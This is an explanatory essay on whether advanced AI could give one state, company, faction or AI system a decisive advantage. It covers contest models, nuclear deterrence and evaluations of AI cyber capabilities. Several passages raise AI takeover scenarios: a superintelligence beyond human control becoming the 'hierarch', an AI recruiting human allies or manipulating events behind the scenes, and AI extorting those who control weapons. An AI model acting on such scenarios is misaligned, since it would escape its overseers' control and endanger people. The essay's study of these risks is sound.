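# Whether advanced AI could give one actor a decisive advantage in biology and influence operations

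## What a decisive advantage is, and who has claimed AI could give one

A decisive strategic advantage, or decisive advantage, is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival and keep them from recovering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into debates about artificial intelligence (AI) with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People have argued since then over whether the first state or company to build sufficiently capable AI would dominate the rest, mostly with weapons and computer networks in mind. AI could also put one actor ahead in biological research, which produces medicines as well as weapons, and in influence operations, organised and usually concealed efforts to change what a population or its leaders believe or do. Far fewer writers have worked out whether a lead in either field could be decisive.

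In this debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs most cognitive tasks about as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all of them. Both terms describe a system's abilities, but a decisive advantage also depends on what rivals can do, so it takes a further argument to show that AGI or superintelligence would give one actor such an advantage.

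### Bostrom's definition

*Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, gives his definition of a decisive advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". This is a high bar, and the word "other" means that money, territory and allies count towards it as well as technology.

Bostrom argues that whether the leading AI project gains a decisive advantage depends on how far ahead of the next project it is and how quickly AI improves during that lead. In the historical cases he examined, leaders were ahead by a few months to a few years. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it within weeks, a rival three months behind would not yet have started that jump when the leader finished it. Even a rival that had started might still be far less capable than the leader.

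*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could form a singleton by using that lead to stop everyone else from catching up. The agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine.

Later writers include this permanence in the definition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely. Nobody can show in advance that a position will last indefinitely, so the practical test is whether the losers could rebuild. A state that wins a war fails this test if it faces the same enemy, rearmed, ten years later.

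Grace's guide also includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. The group usually sells or leases the tool, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. Grace adds that the copies of an AI system could together outproduce all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if they worked for thousands of different owners.

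### Lesser kinds of power

The ability to kill a million people would not by itself give a group a decisive advantage, because mass killing does not make survivors obey or protect the killers from retaliation. Threatening it can extract concessions, but the victims keep their armies and laboratories, and they have strong reason to prepare for the next demand. Much of what people fear from AI and biology is a capability of this kind.

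Deterrence also differs from a decisive advantage, which ends a rival's independence rather than protecting it. A state deters an attack when it can make the attacker lose more than it would gain. The United States and Russia can each destroy the other, but neither can dictate how the other runs its affairs. To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, an actor would have to destroy the other side's arsenal, block it, or somehow ensure that its leaders never used it.

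An air force with stealthier aircraft has an ordinary advantage, because its opponents can compensate with something else. So does a company whose product takes most of a market, because it still answers to courts and tax authorities. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who makes the boldest claims for AI, draws the same distinction. He writes that a country can fall behind on stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but he thinks superintelligence is the exception.

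### Who the one actor might be

Most authors assume the actor would be a state, usually the United States or China. But companies build the leading systems, so a company could hold the critical capability first. To turn it into a decisive advantage, the company would have to prevail over its own government as well as its competitors. Bostrom expected large powers that saw a project nearing such an advantage to monitor it or take control of it. He also pointed out that thousands of people might build a system while only a handful direct it.

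That handful could be a faction within a state, such as a head of government, a military command, or a few officials and executives. It would then face domestic rivals such as courts, legislatures, voters and the rest of the army. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list "authoritarian power grabs" among the ways an American national AI project could go wrong even if it beat every foreign competitor. A faction would have little use for a weapon that would kill its own countrymen but would gain a lot from controlling what they believe, so the relative importance of biology and influence operations depends on the actor.

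The last candidate to hold a decisive advantage is the AI system itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that a state with such an advantage could replace the current anarchy among nations with a hierarchy, and that a superintelligence beyond human control "might itself become the hierarch". Bostrom thought a machine with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it fully.

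### The two domains and their vocabulary

Biology here covers weapons, medical countermeasures (the vaccines, drugs and tests used against a disease agent) and the research capacity behind both, which also produces new treatments, crops and industrial processes. An actor might therefore lead in biology without having any weapons. Influence operations here include covert campaigns in foreign countries, a government's propaganda at home, and efforts to persuade a few officials in private.

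Three terms are central in both domains. The first, uplift, is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they had before. Suppose 70% of people who fill in their own tax returns get the form right with the printed instructions, and 85% do with an AI assistant. The uplift is 15 percentage points, however well the assistant would score on an accountancy exam. A model can therefore score highly on tests of knowledge and still give little uplift, if its users already did the task well with a search engine.

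The offence–defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given effort by an attacker. If a bicycle thief's £20 bolt cutter can cut every lock that costs less than £80, the owner has to spend four times as much as the thief, and the balance favours theft. The balance can shift without anyone becoming cleverer, for instance when the owner starts keeping the bicycle indoors.

A restaurant owner runs an influence operation if he writes fifty reviews under invented names, half praising his own kitchen and half complaining of food poisoning at the restaurant across the street. He has organised the effort, hidden its source and tried to change what other people do. It may still fail, because diners may never see the reviews, or may see them and go where their friends go.

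### The claims

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team before he published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. As Lawfare noted, he was also raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis, so he had a stake in readers believing it. The core of his military argument, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, is that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. By his figures, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence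 could be as decisive.

The arithmetic roughly holds on his premises. At a century of progress per decade, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. A six-month lead equals only about five years, well short of the Gulf War gap. Yet he writes in his most quoted sentence that it is "plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". That claim also requires a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems so fast that a few months separate roughly human-level machines from much superior ones. Without it, the lead would have to be years long to be decisive.

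Aschenbrenner also argues that the leader could disarm even a nuclear power by finding its submarines, sabotaging its launchers with tiny drones and shooting down whatever remained. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that very advanced AI might well be decisive against rivals with today's systems, but that rivals are more likely to have AI only slightly behind the leader's.

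Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang use more careful terms in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), distinguishing two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence in place, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, leaving the fate of its rivals "subject to its will". Only the monopoly is a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival project that came close to a monopoly, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres.

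Jim Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, put a more tentative version to a United States Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, names these:

- "wonder weapons", which might suddenly give the first mover a decisive military capability
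- systemic shifts in the balance of power, as armed forces take up AI at scale
- non-experts whom AI helps to build dangerous weapons
- AI systems that act as independent players on the world stage
- instability caused by the race itself

The example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", a phrase adapted from nuclear strategy for an attack that leaves the victim unable to hit back. Mitre says that AGI might enable one, but he does not predict it. His point about systemic shifts counts against a decisive advantage for whoever gets AGI first. He told the senators that in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first.

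None of these authors shows in any detail how a lead in AI would become control over other people. Barnett and Scher, who take the prospect of superintelligence very seriously, name turning a lead into control as one of the difficulties a national project would have to overcome, and they include how to do it in their list of unanswered research questions.

### Where biology and persuasion appear

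The examples supporting these arguments come overwhelmingly from cyber operations, conventional war and nuclear forces. This is still true of two 2026 papers, one by Rendall and colleagues and the other, *AI and International Security*, written at OpenAI by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues.

| Source | Main examples | Biology | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Gulf War, nuclear forces, hacking, drones | A clause on selective weapons and withheld cures; later passages on terrorists and North Korea | A dictator's hold over his own population |
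| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cyberweapons, drones, submarine detection, missile defence | A terrorist threat, separate from the superweapons | A "fog of war machine" that misleads rivals about intentions and capabilities |
| Mitre | A disabling cyber strike | Only weapons of mass destruction in general | None |
| Pruet and colleagues | Undersea sensing and nuclear submarines | One of several threats that AI may make cheaper | Central to the subject, but outside the paper's scope |
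| Rendall and colleagues | Nuclear deterrence, automated warfare | New weapons that could favour attackers | Propaganda that adds to confusion in a crisis |

Some of this has innocent explanations. Mitre was addressing a subcommittee on cybersecurity. Strategists also know nuclear history well, and it gives them a clear picture of how a contest ends, with one strike that destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate. There is no comparable picture of how a vaccine programme or a propaganda campaign would end one.

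The people who worry most about mass manipulation are mostly not those who expect one actor to win outright, judging by how *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups expert opinion. In the "dominance doctrine", the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power, and the paper's list of ways this might happen gives bioweapons a single word. Mass manipulation appears under the "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work but do not expect it to let one actor prevail over all others.

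When Aschenbrenner discusses biology more than in passing, he describes terrorists with cheap weapons and a North Korea that holds other countries hostage. These are cases of great harm or blackmail, not of decisive advantage. The only decisive biological weapon he suggests is one that might spare the attacker's side, or whose cure the attacker might keep to itself, and he offers no evidence that either is feasible.

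The best-known historical analogy for a decisive advantage involves a good deal of biology and persuasion. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. Readers of Grace's guide had argued over the same case a decade earlier. One held that a few hundred men with superior technology had twice conquered empires of millions. Others replied that the invaders carried diseases to which they were immune, and that many local rebels had joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, answered that an AI could recruit allies too. He said its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them or manipulating events from behind the scenes. The comment thread offers only an analogy, which proves little. The epidemics were also accidental, and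 they were so one-sided because the invaders had gained immunity through long exposure to the same diseases, which a lead in research would not provide.

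## The conditions under which a lead becomes winner-take-all

The coalition that routed Iraq in 1991 is Aschenbrenner's model of a decisive lead, but it did not gain a decisive advantage. Its armies stopped short of Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. A lead is decisive only if four conditions hold at once:

1. The leader can convert the lead into an effect in the world before a rival has the same capability.
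2. Rivals cannot defend themselves against that effect.
3. Rivals cannot retaliate at a price the leader would refuse to pay.
4. The gain locks in, so that the losers cannot rebuild.

The conditions have to hold against every rival, so one rival with good defences or a credible threat is enough to keep a lead from becoming winner-take-all.

A contest is winner-take-all if a small lead in capability brings nearly all of the gain. A patent race can work like this, since the firm that files a day late gets nothing, but the winner gains no power to impose its will on anyone.

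### How much a lead is worth

Economists describe contests with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, credits the usual version to Gordon Tullock, who was studying how people compete for favours such as a monopoly licence. If one side puts in effort x and the other puts in effort y, the first side wins with probability

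$$p = \frac{x^m}{x^m + y^m}$$

In a contest over something divisible, p can instead stand for the share of the prize that the first side gets.

The exponent m sets how strongly relative effort affects the outcome. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls it the "decisiveness parameter". If one side puts in twice its rival's effort, so that x is 2 and y is 1, it wins with probability 2/3, or 67%, when m is 1. When m is 0.5, the effective lead shrinks to the square root of 2 against 1, and the probability falls to 59%. When m is 5, the effective lead grows to 32 against 1, and the probability rises to 97%.

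| m | 10% more effort | Twice the effort | Ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| 5 | 62% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Of these four values, only m = 50 makes the contest winner-take-all, because it is the only one at which a 10% lead makes victory nearly certain. At m = 5, a small lead helps, but a lead must be large to be overwhelming. In the limit as m grows, the side that exerts more effort always wins, as the highest bidder does in an auction.

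The table shows two ways to defend the claim that a few months' lead in AI could be decisive. One can argue that m is very high, or that those few months would produce an enormous ratio of x to y. Aschenbrenner makes the second argument with his billions of automated scientists. Both are factual claims that the formula cannot settle.

Hirshleifer had doubts about the formula. Because only the ratio counts, a side that puts in nothing loses everything to an opponent who puts in a penny, so neither peace nor surrender is ever a stable outcome. He proposed a second version, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts:

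$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(y-x)}}$$

Here k has the same role as m in the ratio formula. If k is 0.04, a side with 200 units beats 100 units 98% of the time, but 20 units beat 10 only 60% of the time. The ratio formula gives the same odds in both cases. Hirshleifer thought the ratio version suits idealised combat, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He preferred the difference version where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the victor gets tired. Ewerhart, an economist at the University of Zurich, notes that the ratio version is still the most popular, although it fits accounts of military practice badly. Those accounts suggest that extra troops bring increasing returns until a side matches its enemy, and diminishing returns after that.

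Both versions leave out time and retaliation. They describe a single contest, settled at once, with each side's effort already in place. Because p measures only the chance of winning, a state with a 97% chance of victory might still lose its largest cities.

### Converting the lead in time

If one state acquires a capability six months before its only rival and needs four weeks to put it into use, it has about 22 weeks to use it against an opponent with nothing comparable.

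Now suppose conversion takes three years because factories have to be built and people trained. The rival acquires the same capability in month 6, so by the time the leader is ready in month 36, the rival has had 30 months to prepare a defence with equally good tools. If the rival also needs three years, the leader still finishes six months earlier, but against an opponent that expected it. If the rival needs only two years, it finishes in month 30, six months before the original leader.

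The political scientist James Fearon expects that turning AI advances into military capability will usually be slow. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he imagines an AI system with brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work. People would still have to turn those ideas into factories and production lines, and an armed force would then have to make thousands of small decisions about how to use the drones. The people making those decisions want different things and keep information to themselves, and greater intelligence does not solve that problem. He allows that solving a well-defined computational problem can sometimes lead almost immediately to a practical result.

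Two other chapters in the same collection present similar views. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the gap between the major powers to be too short for the leader to reshape the international order. They add that the leader would not know how long its lead would last, which is a reason for caution. These are expert expectations, and none of the three chapters measures a conversion time.

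The argument that a lead in AI would be decisive depends on that lead quickly becoming a practical advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who thinks a state should race to build superintelligence must believe, among other things, that it would bring a very rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. If the improvement were gradual, they argue, other states could run their own projects and stay roughly level.

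### When more effort helps the defender

The offence–defence balance can change as both sides spend more, although strategists often describe it as a fixed ratio. They call the balance 3 to 1 if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this implies $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million, which need not be true. A wall along a whole border, for example, is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because attackers can go round the shorter wall.

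In their simplest model, a software program has ten undiscovered flaws, and an attacker and a defender each search for them at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone has found. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have A × (10 − D)/10 usable flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker makes equal effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes double the effort |
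|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

As both sides spend more, the attacker does better at first and then worse. Once the defender has found all ten flaws, even a 100-to-1 lead gives the attacker no more advantage than a 2-to-1 lead, which is none. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same reversal in a model of ground invasion. When both armies are small, the attacker can mass its troops against a thinly held point, but when both are large, the defender can hold the whole front densely.

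They give four properties that together are enough to produce the reversal:

- A defender who fully covers a point of attack wins at that point.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point that the defender has covered badly.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any of them.

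Missile defence probably lacks the second property, because interceptors fired in very large numbers would get in one another's way. Suppose each interceptor hits half the time and the defender fires two at every incoming missile. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, or 2.5 out of 10 and 25 out of 100. If both sides keep building at the same rate, the attacker's position keeps improving.

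For AI, the result depends on both sides having the tools. Automation multiplies the effort each side can put into a search, which could move a contest past the point where it begins to favour the defender. But if only the attacker has the new tool and finds all ten flaws in a system while the defender finds two, the attacker can still use the other eight. A leader could exploit that gap for as long as its lead lasted. Garfinkel and Dafoe model a single round of conflict and leave attacks with pathogens for future work, so their result does not automatically apply to biology.

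An advantage for attackers does not necessarily favour the leader, since rivals can attack too. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They fare worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy spending and any war that breaks out is large. When the advantage is strong, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper.

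### Rivals who can still destroy cities

The atomic bomb made it possible to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon bases his case against decisive AI advantages on this change. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and 7% of that of the United States, and before 1945 a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless it had a strong ally. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, yet it cannot safely invade and has not been able to make the Kim family give up its weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, where size and skill decide the match, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where the side willing to run the higher risk can win. A bigger economy or better drones therefore help much more in a conventional war than in a nuclear crisis.

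An AI leader hoping to escape this with a first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same time. If the strike required 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, all of them would work in only 37% of attempts. Planners would add backups, but they could never rehearse the whole attack against the real enemy.

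The rival would also respond, perhaps by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, building decoys or moving its submarines. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, the great powers could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently partly out of concern about American missile defences. A leader that relied on missile defence instead would be limited by how many missiles its interceptors could stop, although Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated this for a warship rather than a country.

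Fearon argues in part that some things are impossible for any machine to predict, however intelligent it is. If a general chose his line of attack by flipping coins in a private room, an AI system could not know the result before he gave the order. A war between great powers depends on so many interacting causes that nobody could gather the information needed to forecast it. Fearon compares this to predicting next week's lottery numbers. There is also no test data for an event that has never happened. An AI system might produce a better estimate of a first strike's chances, but a leader would have little way to tell it from a worse one.

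Nuclear deterrence would not protect every rival. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that an AI leader could use improved conventional forces against them, or to seize marginal territory from a nuclear power that did not care enough to escalate. Nor would an arsenal protect a country from a faction within its own government, which might control the arsenal. Influence operations matter here because Fearon has no answer if AI could brainwash or extort the people who control the weapons, though he doubts that AI will be able to control minds so reliably.

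### Whether AI could undermine retaliation

Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could disarm even a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman agree that a decisive military advantage would require disarming nuclear rivals, since a rival that could still retaliate would still deter an attack. But they offer no evidence that superintelligence could do this. They assume it for the sake of argument, to show that people who accept this claim should not want a race.

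Katzke and Futerman argue that if an American project to build superintelligence would cancel China's and Russia's nuclear deterrents, both countries would have good reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before it was finished. A limited attack with conventional or cyber weapons might look less dangerous to them than waiting. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger the state that built it if that state lost control of it. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have great power at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the others to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would race whatever the others did. They think a reliable way to check that nobody was building superintelligence could prevent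 the race.

Fearon concedes that if the rival left its forces as they were, AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed and reduce the damage from retaliation. But he expects the rival to adapt, at a speed that depends on its politics and its armed forces. The condition about retaliation therefore also depends on timing, because the leader would have to strike before the rival had hidden or multiplied its weapons. Fearon's claim that AGI "will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution" is firmer than his arguments allow. They show that a first strike is unlikely to succeed and that an attacker could not be sure it would. That is a strong reason not to try, since even a 5% chance of losing several cities is terrible. But it might not stop a leader who trusted an AI's estimate of the odds, or who believed that waiting was worse.

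### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers expect of AGI than on what it can do or when it arrives. A government that thought its rival was about to become unbeatable might attack to prevent it, even if the rival's advantage was imaginary. He cites Japan, which began a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similar desperation if they expected a decisive defeat in the AI race.

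He does not think such a war is likely. The harm from a major war between great powers is so obvious that he expects it to remain the easiest kind of conflict to deter. He worries more about sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations, which look cheap and deniable and could escalate. China might also see no reason to attack if it expected to follow closely and put the technology to better use. Fearon similarly doubts that a leader would launch a planned first strike just because it offered better odds. He sees more danger in a crisis where two governments each fear that the other will strike first.

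A false belief about AI can start a war without giving anyone a decisive advantage. It can also shorten a real lead if it provokes rivals to sabotage the leader's laboratories. Mueller advises whoever is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, and notes that companies looking for investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

A bluff could help the leader for a while if the rival gave in. In Hirshleifer's difference version, a side that values the prize much less than its opponent does may do best by making no effort. But a government that gave in because it overestimated the leader's power would have strong reason to resist once it learned the truth.

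### Whether the gain lasts

A gain most easily becomes permanent when winning one round makes it easier to win the next. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* argues that, in conflict generally, this effect makes one side likely to dominate in the long run, depending on the decisiveness parameter.

Suppose two sides divide a prize according to Tullock's formula and then put everything they won into the next round. In this simple version, leads grow if m is above 1 and shrink if it is below. With m = 2, a 10% lead grows to 21% after one round and 46% after two, and after five rounds the leader has 21 times as much as its rival. With m = 0.5, a 2-to-1 lead falls to 1.41 to 1, then to 1.19 to 1, and the two sides end up almost level.

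In practice, winners seldom reinvest everything they gain. Losers can also recover by retreating to places the winner cannot reach, forming alliances against it, or buying or stealing the method that defeated them. If the advantage consists mainly of knowledge, a loser that obtains it starts the next round nearly level with the winner. To prevent this, the leader has to keep the knowledge secret, destroy its rivals' means of using it, or stay far enough ahead that what they copy is already obsolete.

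## Cyber operations as the comparison case

The usual example of a decisive lead is a lead in cyber operations, which break into computer systems to spy, steal or do damage. Such a lead consists almost entirely of knowledge, and knowledge that a rival can copy is a poor basis for permanent dominance. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a model that could attack software better than any other known system. The months that followed give a rough measure of how much advantage such a lead gives and how long it lasts.

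### Why a lead in software looks decisive

AI systems improve fastest at tasks whose results they can check immediately, such as breaking into a computer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes a "tight feedback loop" between training an AI system and using it in cyber operations. The system can produce its own training data by experimenting or playing attacker against defender. A new attack program needs only computers, without the factory and firing range that a new missile requires, and its owner can copy it for almost nothing. The conversion time can therefore be very short.

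Automation made cyberattacks far more damaging even before modern AI. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a 2026 podcast, the former White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan cites NotPetya, a 2017 Russian attack that spread automatically and probably caused more than $10 billion of damage.

Secrecy helps the attacker too. A zero-day is a flaw that a program's makers do not know about and so cannot repair. Michael Sulmeyer, a former United States assistant secretary of defence and the podcast's other guest, describes success in cyberspace as a race in which attackers try to use a flaw before defenders can find it, write a patch to fix it and get the patch onto everyone's machines. While only the attacker knows of the flaw, he says, "it's pretty open season".

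Suppose an attacker finds a flaw on day 0 and can use it from day 3. The defender finds the same flaw on day 60, takes 10 days to write a patch and needs another 30 to install it everywhere. The last machines stay exposed until day 100, so the attacker has 97 days to use the flaw. If a better tool lets the defender find the flaw on day 5, the exposure still lasts until day 45, because writing and installing the patch still take 40 days. If those steps also shrink to three days in total, the exposure ends on day 8.

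A defender with an excellent tool for finding flaws can still be attacked before those flaws are fixed. Some companies have stopped supporting software that people still use, so nobody writes patches for it. Power stations and water systems may run for months or years without a break, and their operators cannot stop them every week for an update. A patch can also help attackers, since it shows them what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a freely downloadable model turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update.

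### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, the company said the model had found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers), 99% of them still unrepaired at the time of the announcement. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also said that its engineers "with no formal security training" had asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woken up to a complete, working program for exploiting one. The company said it had not set out to train this ability.

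Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a few dozen organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain that the company expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted defenders to have a head start. They report that by late September the participants had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

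That figure counts the flaws defenders found, and finding flaws is easier than repairing them. Soon after the launch, Sulmeyer proposed a harder test, which the figure does not answer: whether, six months later, the participants would have patched the serious flaws and made intruders' work noticeably more difficult.

Glasswing also shows that the effects of a lead depend on how the leader uses it. When the American government discovers a flaw, it uses an official process to weigh the value of repairing it against that of keeping it for espionage or attack. Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, sees Glasswing as one of the first attempts by a private company to manage the same trade-off. Anthropic used its lead mostly to strengthen other people's defences. A government could have kept the flaws secret, and Buchanan thinks China would have done so.

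### Testing the claims

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a company network for practice attacks. Completing the range requires 32 successive steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

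In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Both companies' models were well above AISI's earlier trend, in which the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete doubled every 4.7 months.

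These tests made the attacker's job easier. AISI gave the models their initial access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding flaws from writing exploits for them, two abilities that Anthropic had claimed together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

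The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But people may have been searching much harder, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, widely used and heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than those tools.

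Epoch still concluded that the claims were more than hype. Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits and raised fewer false alarms, which saves human experts a lot of checking. But the evidence supports a smaller lead than Anthropic's announcement suggested. If earlier models could already find many of the same flaws, Anthropic's rivals could have found more of them than the phrase "thousands of zero-days" implies.

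### How long Anthropic was alone

Goldstein wrote in April that OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind. That same month, GPT-5.5 equalled the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's range, but according to Epoch, the version Anthropic gave to Glasswing participants was much better at writing exploits. By 23 June, eleven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Some standard tests had become too easy to separate the best models, so this does not prove that OpenAI had caught up in every respect. Still, Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor probably lasted a few months at most.

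Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, took longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. On standalone cyber exercises, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, but on the simulated networks it was nearly seven months behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the exercises and did worse on the networks. AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. At the rate of progress AISI estimated earlier, a lead of 4 to 7 months means the leading model can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long.

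AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

| Model | Released | Who could use it | The Last Ones completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | The public | 0 of 10 |
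| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Glasswing participants | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | The public | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Anyone, open-weight | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Anyone, open-weight | 1 of 10 |

Despite its single success, Kimi K3 is still behind the leading models. In a separate test with 41 known browser flaws, it never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models produced one for 20 of the flaws on average.

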